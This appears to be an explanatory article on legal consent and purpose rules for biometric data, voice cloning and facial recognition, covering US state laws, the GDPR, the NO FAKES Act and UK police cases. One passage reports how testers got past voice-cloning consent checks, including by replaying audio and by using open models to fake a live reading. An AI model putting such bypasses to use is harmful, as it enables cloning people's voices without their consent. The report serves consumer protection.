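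The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2025 and covers organisations that hold any amount of biometric data. Before collecting it, they must explain what they will collect, why, for how long and whether they will pass it to a contractor, and they must get consent. A shop may not charge customers more for refusing, or turn them away unless the biometric check is necessary for the service. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Unveils New Privacy Rules* notes that, under state rules, employers need written or electronic consent from their staff, and fresh consent for a new purpose.

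Colorado employers may still require that consent as a condition of employment for four purposes, including access to secure places and recording when the working day starts and ends. Under the act, this consent counts as freely given if it meets the state's general definition of consent. Employers may not require consent to other uses, or punish a refusal, unless employees would reasonably expect those uses given their role.

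| | GDPR | Illinois | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Explicit statement | Written release | Not prescribed | Clear notice and consent |
| Can an employer insist on it? | Almost never | Yes | Statute is silent | Yes, for four purposes |
| Latest deletion | On withdrawal, or once no longer needed | Three years after last contact | One year after the purpose ends | Two years after last contact |
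| Who enforces it | Authorities and individuals | Individuals | Attorney general | State attorney general and district attorneys |

### Where consent fails

Sweden's first GDPR fine concerned a school in Skellefteå that had tested facial recognition for taking attendance with 22 students. According to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, their guardians had given explicit consent, and students could opt out. The Swedish data protection authority, now called IMY, still rejected the consent in 2019 because of the clear imbalance between the school and its students. It fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about 20,000 euros, and a court later upheld the decision, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

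Panopticon's *Facial recognition* (2019), a post on a British legal blog, objects that it must be possible to consent to a school pilot of this kind. The objection has some force, since the school had asked the families and let them decline, and it is hard to see what more it could have done to make the choice free. But IMY also found that scanning faces was disproportionate because a school can take attendance by less intrusive means, and this reason would have applied however free the consent was. The same pilot had also tested a tag for students to carry, according to a course paper by Gaidis at Brown University. An organisation that relies on the consent exception in Article 9 must still respect the GDPR's other principles.

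Consent can also fail between parties that have no such relationship, if a company requires it as a condition of using a service. In the Yoti case the AEPD decided that users had not freely consented to having their facial templates stored, because they could not use the app otherwise. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body, calls this a Catch-22 in Biometric Update's *AVPA warns that Spanish regulator's biometrics decision could tank EU Wallet scheme*. A provider must offer a non-biometric alternative for consent to be valid, but an alternative such as a PIN can be shared, so the provider can no longer be sure that the person holding the phone is the person whose identity the app verified. The security concern is reasonable, but AVPA acknowledges that the EU's planned identity wallet accepts a PIN as an alternative, so the wallet's designers apparently think the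 loss of assurance is tolerable.

In a one-to-many search, the operator cannot limit the processing to people who agreed to it. Suppose a hotel wants to greet regular guests by name, and 50 of them sign up. The software has to compute a template for each person who enters the lobby and compare it with the gallery before it can tell whether that person signed up. By then it has already processed the data of people who never consented. The European Data Protection Board uses almost the same example in its guidelines on video cameras, and concludes that the hotel would need the consent of all the other guests as well.

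The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-143* (2025) requires schools to get consent for some uses of face recognition but not others. A school that uses the technology in a lesson needs a separate opt-in form signed by the parents and, from sixth grade up, by the student too. A school that searches its cameras for a missing student or for someone who has threatened the school only has to notify families and staff and put up signs at the entrances. It could hardly get a signature from every visitor or from the person who made the threat. The law instead limits this use by requiring the school to switch the system off, or at least stop identifying anyone, once it has found the person.

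Consent to a stored template is also hard to take back after a leak because a face cannot be changed, which the Colorado legislature gave as a reason for its act. A company can switch to a model that produces different numbers and enrol everyone again. But a thief who has the old template and the old model can still compare the template with new photographs of the same person, and the model is easy to get if it is on sale or has open weights. Withdrawing consent obliges the company to delete its own copy of the template but does not remove the thief's copy.

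### The argument that nobody can consent

In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), the philosopher Evan Selinger and the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog think these failures are too deep for better consent forms to fix. They build on the work of Nancy Kim, a legal scholar who argues that consent cannot make every activity legitimate. For consent to work, a person must roughly understand what they are agreeing to, and the greater the threat to their autonomy, the better the conditions for choosing must be.

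Selinger and Hartzog argue that facial surveillance cannot meet this requirement, because its risks to the individual are too opaque. Someone who lets a shop recognise them today cannot know which database the shop will join later, who will buy the company or what a future government will demand from it. Individual choices also do not protect collective interests such as obscurity, the protection people enjoy because strangers would find it hard to learn who they are. Each person who agrees makes it a little more worthwhile to install cameras and a little more normal to be scanned, and part of the harm falls on others. So even fully informed consent would not settle whether the surveillance is acceptable. Selinger and Hartzog are also sceptical of consent as a justification for one-to-one verification, though their main target is surveillance.

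The best reply accepts most of this argument for street cameras but rejects it for enrolment. A person who enrols in a system at a particular door knows who runs it and what it does. They have to register, and they can use an alternative or withdraw. If the template stays on a card they carry, most of the unforeseeable uses disappear because nobody else holds it. On this view, the opacity comes from certain designs, which the law can forbid.

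Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, answers that even apparently benign uses accustom people to the technology, and calls for a ban. In *Privacy Nicks* (2024), he, Selinger and Johanna Gunawan had argued more broadly that the law measures privacy violations against what people expect, and that small intrusions gradually lower those expectations. The enrolment reply does not address this prediction about society, because a person can validly consent to something that is bad for everyone in the long run.

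### An office door with a badge option

A hypothetical company with 400 employees installs face recognition at its office entrance and offers a badge to anyone who prefers one. Of the employees, 300 enrol and 100 take the badge. About 40 visitors also come each day.

In one design, a camera in the lobby scans everyone who approaches and unlocks the door when it recognises an enrolled employee. On a normal day it scans 440 people, 140 of whom never consented. The badge option does not help them, because the camera processes their faces as they walk to the badge reader. This alone would put the company in breach of the GDPR. The door also illustrates Selinger and Hartzog's opacity argument, because the company could use the same camera and its gallery of 300 faces to log who comes late and who leaves with whom.

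In the other design, each enrolled employee carries a card that stores their template. They hold it against a reader and look into a small camera, which takes a picture only then and compares it with the template. The camera scans nobody else, the company keeps no gallery, and an employee can withdraw by handing in the card. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video cameras describe a similar entrance. Under the guidelines, the person must trigger the check, for example by pushing a button, and the operator must always offer another way in, such as a badge or key.

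Employees may still not be free to refuse, because an employer has power over its staff, as a school has over its students. The Board accepts employees' consent only exceptionally, when refusing has no adverse consequences. The badge would have to open the same door, without a longer queue or a note in a personnel file. If the company later removed the badge readers because few people used them, the consent of those who had enrolled would also lose its basis.

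The badge also weakens the case for the face reader. If a badge secures the door well enough for 100 people, the company can hardly claim that it needs the other 300 people's faces. IMY reasoned this way about attendance. The company could answer that the reader is a convenience for people who want it. The Board accepted a purpose of this kind when it approved two designs for willing airport passengers, but both left passengers in control of their templates. The Spanish airport operator Aena stored templates in a central database and received a fine, even though passengers could board without the system. According to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined 11M over biometric boarding program*, the AEPD found that the risk of a breach appeared to outweigh the benefits and that Aena had not properly documented consent.

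In Illinois, the company could drop the badge option and require every employee to sign a release. If it forgot to get the releases, it would owe up to 400,000 dollars for negligent collection from 400 people. Under *Cothron*, a year of entries and exits could have brought that to 200 million dollars. Colorado would also let the company require face recognition at a secure door, but not let it keep the data to track employees' locations. Neither state's act ensures that employees can say no, and Selinger and Hartzog's criticism is more persuasive against these acts than against the card design under the GDPR.

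The card design would need no consent under the Commission's proposed GDPR exception for verification, because the template stays under the employee's sole control. The EU's data protection bodies welcomed the exception, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they asked for wording that would favour less intrusive methods where these are reasonable. France objected that any organisation could then introduce biometric checks merely because the technology was available, according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). EU governments agreed their joint position on the wider package in October 2026 and will next negotiate with the Parliament.

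## Consent to have one's voice copied

Copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice. Section 114 of the US Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds in an old one, however closely. This usually covers voice clones, because the generated speech contains none of the audio from the speaker's sample. Biometric privacy laws help only earlier, when the voice data is collected. Illinois requires a company to get a written release before it takes a voiceprint, but its law gives the speaker no control over an audiobook or advert later made with a copy of the voice. The speaker needs a right in the voice itself to control those uses, and in the United States that right still comes mainly from state law.

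### From sound-alikes to digital replicas

Most US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court applied California's version to an imitated voice. Ford's advertising agency had wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial. When her agent declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as she could. The court let Midler sue even though the agency had a licence for the song and nobody had copied a recording.

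The rule in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* protects few people, because it covers only a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice when a seller deliberately imitates it to sell a product. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, concerns a federal bill on the subject and mentions a Baltimore case. Police there arrested a high school's athletic director over an AI-generated recording in which the principal seemed to make racist remarks. The principal was not famous and the recording advertised nothing, so the *Midler* rule would not have helped.

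Newer state laws drop some of these conditions. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives everyone, famous or not, a property right in their voice and covers simulations as well as the real voice. It also makes some distributors of cloning tools liable. Illinois law has covered digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated versions of a person's voice or likeness, since January 2025. Arkansas and Montana passed their own laws later that year.

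California and New York also regulate the contract in which a performer consents. Since January 2025, neither state enforces a digital replica clause that meets three conditions: it lets a company use the replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. A vague clause can therefore still be enforceable if the performer had a lawyer, presumably because the lawyer is expected to object to vague terms.

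New York added two more laws in December 2025. One requires the consent of heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's likeness. The other, in force since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", AI-generated figures that do not resemble any identifiable person. There is no real person who could consent, so the legislature required disclosure instead. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio-only adverts, so a radio commercial with an invented voice needs no label.

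### What two voice actors agreed to

The lawsuit *Lehrman v. Lovo* depends on what the New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage agreed to beyond making recordings. Anonymous clients on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, hired them in 2019 and 2020 to read scripts. Lehrman earned $1,200, and when he asked what the recordings were for, the client said academic research only. Sage earned $400 for what the client described as test scripts for radio adverts, which would stay inside the company.

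According to the complaint, the clients worked for Lovo, a California company that sells synthetic speech. Lovo allegedly built two voices from the recordings and offered them to its customers under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lehrman learned of this in 2023, when he heard what sounded like his own voice on a podcast about the Hollywood strikes.

In July 2025 Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, decided which claims against Lovo could go ahead. He had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so his ruling does not establish what the company did.

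| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Copyright: the clones imitate the recordings | Dismissed, because copyright law allows imitation |
| Copyright: Lovo trained its model on the recordings | Dismissed for lack of detail, with a chance to amend |
| Copyright: Lovo used Sage's original recordings beyond what she had allowed | Goes ahead |
| Federal trademark law: false association and false advertising | Dismissed |
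| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| New York Civil Rights Law: use of a voice for trade without written consent | Goes ahead |
| New York consumer protection law | Goes ahead |

Most of the federal claims failed, so the actors had to rely mainly on state law and the agreements they had made in Fiverr messages. New York's Civil Rights Law dates from 1903, and its section on commercial use covers a person's voice but doesn't mention computers. The judge accepted that the section could apply to a voice clone. If Lovo had taken the voices from an online video, there would have been no contract to breach, and in a state without a similar statute the actors would have had few grounds to sue.

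The case also shows why asking only whether someone said yes is a poor test of consent. Lehrman and Sage willingly recorded their voices for money and knew that the client would keep the files, but they had not agreed to compete with copies of their own voices. The GDPR addresses this by requiring separate consent for each purpose, while American legislators have focused on the terms of the licence.

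### The licence in the NO FAKES Act

Members of Congress have been working on a federal right for about three years. The version of 20 May 2026 is the fourth, after a draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, by the law firm Manatt. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), Blackburn's office announced that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the bill unanimously on 18 June. The committee sent an amended text to the full Senate on 24 June.

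On 30 September Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, blocked it, although he had voted for it in committee (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The Senate could still take an ordinary vote or put the bill in a larger package. In June, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported talks in which the White House would accept the bill and two child-safety measures in exchange for a law blocking state AI laws, but the two sides had not reached a deal when Cruz objected. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

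The committee-reported text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give every individual a right to authorise the use of digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. To count as a replica, a voice must be newly created by computer, highly realistic and readily identifiable as the individual's. This definition excludes human impressionists. It does not specify who must be able to identify the voice, which matters to people like Lehrman, whose voice many listeners know without knowing his name.

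The bill calls this a property right, though people could not sell it during their lifetime, and the committee added that creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. They could only license it, on these terms:

| | Living adult | Living minor | After death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest licence | 10 years | 5 years, and never past the 18th birthday | No separate limit |
| Who signs | The individual | The individual or a representative | The right holder or a representative |
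| Description of uses | Reasonably specific | Reasonably specific | Reasonably specific |
| Court approval | No | Yes | No |

The version introduced in May let an adult's authorised representative sign the licence. The committee removed that option, so a manager could no longer license a singer's voice without the singer's signature. None of the terms for living people apply to a licence governed by a collective bargaining agreement that deals with digital replicas, on the assumption that a union can look after its members.

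The bill does not define "reasonably specific". A licence to narrate one publisher's audiobooks would presumably qualify, and a licence for any purpose in any medium presumably would not. A clause such as "marketing materials for the company and its affiliates" might or might not qualify. If a court found the description too vague, the whole licence would be invalid and the company would have been using the replica without authority. The California and New York contract laws use the same phrase, but only to protect performers who negotiate without help, whereas the federal bill would also apply it to performers with lawyers.

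The bill contains no right to withdraw consent. A narrator who regrets a ten-year licence must wait for it to expire or negotiate, whereas the GDPR lets a gym member withdraw consent to face recognition at any time. Recordings made under the licence could stay in use on its terms after it expires, so an audiobook from the ninth year could still be on sale in the twentieth. On a natural reading, the publisher would need a new licence to generate another book.

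A licence may also be exclusive. A young singer could give a record label sole control over replicas of her voice for ten years, during which she could not license a clone to anyone else. The cap limits the damage from such a deal, but ten years is a large part of most singing careers.

### Consent after death

The right would pass to the heirs, or to whomever the person named in a will, and last 10 years after death. The right holder could then renew it for 5 years at a time, up to 70 years after death, by filing a notice with the Copyright Office and showing that the voice or likeness had been in authorised public use during the previous 2 years.

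The committee made renewal much easier for performers' families by treating a recording or film in which the person is identifiable as public use if it is still on sale. The heirs of a singer whose albums remain on a streaming service would therefore keep the right for the full 70 years, if somebody files the forms. The heirs of someone who never recorded anything would probably lose it after 10 years.

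Heirs of people who died 10 years or more before enactment would have 90 days after the law took effect to register, if they could show recent use. Elvis Presley died in August 1977, so his estate could apparently hold the right until August 2047, 70 years after his death.

After a person dies, they can no longer review a description of intended uses, so their heirs decide whether to consent. Nothing in the bill requires the heirs to do what the person would have wanted. People who feel strongly about this have some reason to use their wills to leave the right to someone they trust.

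### Which uses would need consent

The bill would regulate making a replica available to the public, so someone who clones a neighbour's voice and plays it alone at home would not be liable. To be liable, a person or company that is not an online service would also have to know that the right holder had not authorised the replica, or deliberately avoid finding out. The producers of the podcast that Lehrman heard would probably not meet this condition, since they got a voice called Kyle Snow from a commercial catalogue and had no obvious reason to doubt that it was authorised.

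As introduced in May, the bill made an individual liable for at least $5,000 per unauthorised work and most companies for at least $25,000. Labelling a work as made with AI was no defence. The bill would also have displaced state laws on replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, except for laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and those on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Tennessee's act would have survived, as would California's and New York's contract laws, which predate the cutoff by one day. The bill would largely have displaced the Arkansas and Montana laws of 2025 for songs and films.

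Some uses would need no consent. A genuine news, public affairs or sports report could include a replica that is relevant to its subject. A documentary or biographical film could use a replica to portray someone, and could invent some details, unless it gave the false impression that the person had taken part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody would be exempt when genuine and consistent with the public interest. Fleeting uses would also be exempt, as would adverts for any of these works if the replica is relevant to them. The exemptions would not cover sexually explicit replicas.

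The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill in this form. In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, Mullin (2026) argues for the group that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls it another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms. Cruz raised similar concerns on the Senate floor, asking whether the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, or jokes from the satirical site The Onion, could break the law.

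The objection has most force before a case reaches court. Suppose a comedian posts a video in which a clone of a senator's voice sheepishly reads out the senator's real voting record. A judge would probably consider this satire, but the senator's office can still send the platform a notice. To be sure of avoiding liability, the platform then has to take the video down as soon as it can, and a video site must also remove later uploads of the same file. The comedian may send a counter-notice, but the platform does not have to restore the video and must wait at least 14 days if it does, by which time a joke about that week's vote is worth little. In the May version, the counter-notice needed a notarized signature, a statement under penalty of perjury and an address at which the comedian accepted being sued, while the senator's office needed only its own signature and a statement of good faith.

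The sponsors reply that they wrote the exemptions around recognised free-speech protections, and that the counter-notice is a concession, new in 2026. In the May version, people sending notices had to state that no exemption applied, and anyone who knowingly misstated this, or never considered it in good faith, owed at least $25,000. Copyright's older takedown system has no such minimum. Chris Coons, the Democrat who leads the bill with Blackburn, called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" after Cruz objected. OpenAI and YouTube, which would have to follow its rules, have endorsed the bill.

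The exemptions are fairly broad, and a court could apply them about as well as it applies fair use in copyright. The critics have a stronger case against the 14-day wait. Making it much shorter for replicas of politicians would address a good part of their complaint, and the sponsors could accept this without weakening the protection of singers.

Blackburn presented the bill to the Senate as a tool against online scams. It would cover a fake celebrity advert, but probably not a call in which a cloned voice begs a parent for bail money, because a private call to one person is hard to describe as making something available to the public.

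### The listener's consent

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the called person's prior consent, except in emergencies. On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices, including cloned ones, are artificial voices under the act. Some weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

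The consent of the person being called is separate from that of the person whose voice is copied, and a caller may need both. A car dealer who licenses an actor's voice for sales calls still needs the customers' consent. If the customers have signed up for calls but the dealer has cloned a newsreader's voice without asking, the dealer complies with the telephone act, but the newsreader can sue under the right of publicity.

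The FCC's reading makes cases easier to prove because missing consent is enough, so a victim or state attorney general does not have to show that the caller meant to defraud anyone. Damages are $500 per call, and a court may triple them if the caller acted wilfully. The rule can be enforced only once someone has found the caller.

Under the ruling, somebody who agreed to artificial or prerecorded calls has also agreed to AI voices, even if the form didn't mention them. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to mention AI when asking for consent.

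The ruling carries less weight in court than it did in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the telephone act. A court hearing a lawsuit over an AI call must now interpret the act independently, with respect for the agency's view. It would probably reach the same result as the FCC on AI voices, since computer-generated speech is artificial in any ordinary sense. The FCC's further requirement that telemarketers get written consent looks more vulnerable to challenge, because the act itself requires only express consent.

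### How a service can check

A company that sells voice cloning usually sees only an account, a payment and an audio file. The cheapest check is a box the user ticks to confirm that they have the right to clone the voice. It stops people who had not considered whether they have that right, and it may help the company blame the user later.

In a stronger check, the service shows the user a newly composed sentence and gives them a short time to record themselves reading it aloud. Speech recognition software confirms that the words are right. A speaker verification model then computes an embedding from the new recording and compares it one-to-one with the embedding from the uploaded sample, using a match threshold. The sentence is new each time, so an old interview with the target won't contain it.

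The words a speaker records can serve some of the functions of a licence. For custom voices, Microsoft requires a recording in which speakers give their name and acknowledge that a named company will use their recordings to make a synthetic version of their voice. If Lovo's scripts had included such a statement, Lehrman and Sage would have known they were selling recordings for that purpose.

In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio without the speaker's involvement:

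| Service | Consent check in the test |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration |
| Descript | The speaker reads a consent statement, which also supplies the audio for the clone |
| Resemble AI | The user records the audio live |

The researchers were able to copy voices using the four services that relied on a declaration. They also got around Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer while the service was recording. Four of the six services (Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) required only a name or an email address to open an account. Consumer Reports recommended that services have the speaker read a unique script, roughly as described above.

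The results are more than a year and a half old, and the companies may have changed their checks since. Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in July 2025. The test also covered only six firms, not the rest of the market or open voice models, which people can run at home with no checks.

Those models weaken even a good check. An impostor can have one read the new sentence in the target's voice and submit the result. Developers grade clones by how well they pass speaker verification, so comparing embeddings is unlikely to stop a good one. The service could add a detector of synthetic speech, but the one Baroudi and colleagues tried on meeting recordings flagged far more genuine clips than clones. Requiring the sentence still makes cloning harder for casual users, who may be most of the problem.

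Checking consent also means analysing the voices of people who have not given it. If the uploaded sample belongs to a stranger, the service must compute the stranger's voiceprint to find that the two voices differ. A hotel that looks for enrolled guests in its lobby has the same problem. In Illinois, the service would arguably need a written release from the stranger before computing the voiceprint.

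Some people with an excellent reason to clone a voice cannot pass the check. A patient who has lost the ability to speak, one of the users Jia and colleagues hoped to help, may have years of home videos but be unable to read a sentence aloud. A family that wants to clone a dead parent's voice has the same problem. In such cases, a careful service would need staff to review medical papers or proof of inheritance, which costs much more than a tick box.

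## Purpose: what the system is used for

A call centre records its calls and tells customers that it needs the recordings to settle disputes. It then buys software that estimates from a voice whether the speaker is angry, which the vendor sells for measuring customer satisfaction. Later, a manager runs the software on the employees' side of the recordings to find out who loses their temper. In the EU the vendor may sell this software, but the manager has broken the AI Act. The company has probably broken the GDPR too, because it made the recordings for another purpose.

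### Who decides the purpose

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must specify its purpose when it collects personal data, and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked, what people would expect from their relationship with it, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards it has in place. It can instead ask for fresh consent or rely on a law that permits the new use. Research and statistics generally count as compatible. The organisation bears the burden of proof, and its evidence is mostly documents such as its privacy notice and register of data uses.

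The AI Act relies mainly on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Most high-risk classifications depend on this purpose, so a system has its class before anyone uses it. A face-matching network sold for opening office doors is not high-risk, but the same network sold for searching CCTV footage is.

Other rules depend on the user's purpose. The EU bans real-time identification in public only when the purpose is law enforcement, and its new ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent also depends partly on purpose. Users rarely write their purposes down, so the authorities have to infer them from their conduct.

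| | Purpose of collection | Intended purpose | User's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides it | The organisation that collects the data | The provider | Whoever uses the system |
| When | At collection | Before the system goes on sale | At each use |
| Usual evidence | Privacy notice, consent form, internal records | Instructions, adverts, technical documentation | Messages, searches, what the user did with the result |

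### Reading emotions

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that do this at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the ban exists because employees and students have less power than those who would be watching them, and because the technology's accuracy is in doubt. In other settings, emotion recognition is generally legal but high-risk, and deployers must tell people that it is in use. The agency gives emotion recognition on call-centre employees as an example of a banned use. The other cases in this table come from the European Commission's draft guidelines.

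| People observed | What the software estimates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre employees | Anger | Banned |
| Call-centre customers | Anger or satisfaction | High-risk |
| A concert audience | Whether the mood is turning aggressive | High-risk |
| Players of a video game | Excitement, anger, frustration | High-risk |
| The driver of a car | Drowsiness | Outside the definition |
| A television presenter | How often they smile | Outside the definition |

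The Commission describes the game and the car in almost the same words. Both systems track body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gazes. The car's system falls outside the high-risk class because drowsiness is a physical state, not an emotion. A lorry company can therefore monitor its drivers for fatigue without invoking the safety exception. If it used the same cameras to identify irritable drivers, it would need the exception and would have to persuade an authority that irritability is a safety problem, not just a management one.

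Physical states and emotions are sometimes hard to tell apart. The Commission counts boredom as an emotion when a smartwatch infers it, but a drooping eyelid can be a sign of boredom or of tiredness, which is a physical state. Whether the software falls under the rules then depends on whether its developer labels the output boredom or tiredness.

Purpose can also affect whether software that estimates age and gender is high-risk. According to the Commission, cameras at a border crossing may estimate travellers' age and gender without being high-risk, since neither is a specially protected characteristic under the GDPR. But if the border authority collects the same estimates to assess the risk that foreigners pose, the system could be high-risk under the Act's separate heading on migration.

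### Security in Texas, therapy in Illinois

The Texas consent rule applies only to biometric identifiers captured for a "commercial purpose", which the law never defined. The Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025), written from the vendors' side, says that as a result some companies kept security products off the Texas market, and one county asked the attorney general whether a vendor could provide certain features to its school district. Since 1 January 2026 the consent law has exempted AI systems developed or deployed to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute security incidents, fraud, harassment or any other illegal activity.

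A supermarket in Texas can now compare every customer's face with a list of suspected shoplifters without consent, but it needs consent to use the same cameras to greet members of its loyalty scheme. The association's argument that a consent rule is unworkable for security is hard to dispute, since shoplifters would not consent. But the security exemption has no limit comparable to Colorado's rule that schools must stop identifying people once a search has succeeded. The supermarket decides who goes on the list and how long they stay there.

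Texas law covers one change of purpose. If a developer collects faces or voices under the exemption for AI training and later uses them for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the law's rules on storing and destroying biometric data apply, along with its penalties.

Illinois regulates language models in therapy according to their purpose. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. A therapist may use a chatbot to schedule appointments, handle bills, draft routine messages and help keep therapy notes, but if the therapist records or transcribes sessions for the notes, the client must agree in writing. The chatbot may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and the therapist must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to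 $10,000.

The Illinois act also forbids therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental state, whereas the EU exempts therapeutic systems from its ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools. The rules differ because the EU wanted to protect people from employers and teachers, while Illinois wanted to keep a human in charge of treatment.

The Illinois act is easiest to apply to therapists, whose licences are at stake and whose files record what the software did. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because a user who describes their depression may be looking for therapy while the company offers only a general assistant. The act covers those who provide, advertise or offer therapy and exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so developers have good reason to call their products companions or wellness guides.

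### How purposes drift

Organisations tend to find new uses for the photographs they already hold, because reusing an existing gallery costs far less than building one. US immigration agents, for example, use a smartphone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the face of a person they encounter and search for it in several government databases. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reported that the technology came from the border, where travellers had shown their faces to enter or leave the country, and that agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) now used it on the street.

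In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) describe the app's role in Operation Metro Surge, a campaign that brought thousands of agents to Minnesota early in 2026. They argue that such tools turn immigration enforcement into a dragnet that also catches citizens, and that Black migrants suffer most. NIST found that most algorithms make more false matches among African people, which gives this concern some support.

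A European agency would need a law allowing it to reuse border photographs in this way. The United States has no general principle of purpose limitation. Its Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the sharing of records between federal agencies, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents. It also lets officials within one agency share records they need for their work. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes both ICE and the border service, treats its branches as one agency for this purpose.

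The new purpose can also spread to new users. In *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand agencies a face recognition app for verifying immigration status. The app would also be used to identify people, since an officer who stops a stranger has to know who they are before checking their status.

In Britain, police have searched passport and immigration photographs for the faces of suspects. Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure* reports that campaigners have taken legal action, and that the Home Office, the interior ministry, says police use these photographs only to search existing pictures, not with live cameras. Home Office guidance (2025) lists the requirements police must meet before officials will run such a search. These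 requirements make the new use more orderly, but passport applicants still cannot refuse it.

### Bridges and the police watchlists

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist, at public events in 2017. The force scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was near two deployments in Cardiff, sued the force. The Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds (*Press Summary*, 2020).

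The main issue was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere only "in accordance with the law". The police had a legitimate purpose, but the rules required little more than that a deployment be necessary for law enforcement, and did not settle who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. Besides suspects and people wanted on warrants, the force could list people "where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The court held that the rules left too much to individual officers. It also faulted the force's data protection assessment and its failure to investigate whether the software was biased by race or sex.

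Bridges lost on proportionality. The system had deleted his data almost at once, and the judges thought the effect on him was minor compared with the potential benefits. They added that a negligible effect on one person does not count for more when many others experience it too. Critics of mass scanning, including Selinger and Hartzog, reject this last point.

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, wrote its September 2024 policy to answer the questions of who and where. It allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect infrastructure and threatened public events, and where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be. The situation determines who can be on the watchlist. At a crime hotspot, the force can list people suspected of the main types of offence there only after an officer has named those types and a more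 senior officer has approved them.

Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. Police had stopped Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024, under earlier rules, because the system had matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, and the force later paid him a settlement. On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed the challenge in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The judges found that the policy left no room for arbitrary decisions because its conditions on purpose, people and places all had to be met.

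The claimants had argued that the police could still go almost anywhere busy. The judges answered that the policy selects places by crime, not by how many people pass through, and the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that many busy places do not qualify. The definition of a hotspot is still broad, covering any area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police district. A quarter of every district therefore qualifies on the crime rate alone, however safe the district is, and up to half could qualify on the two measures together.

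This did not affect the outcome, because the claimants challenged only the policy's clarity, not its proportionality. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions open. Big Brother Watch announced an appeal in *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*.

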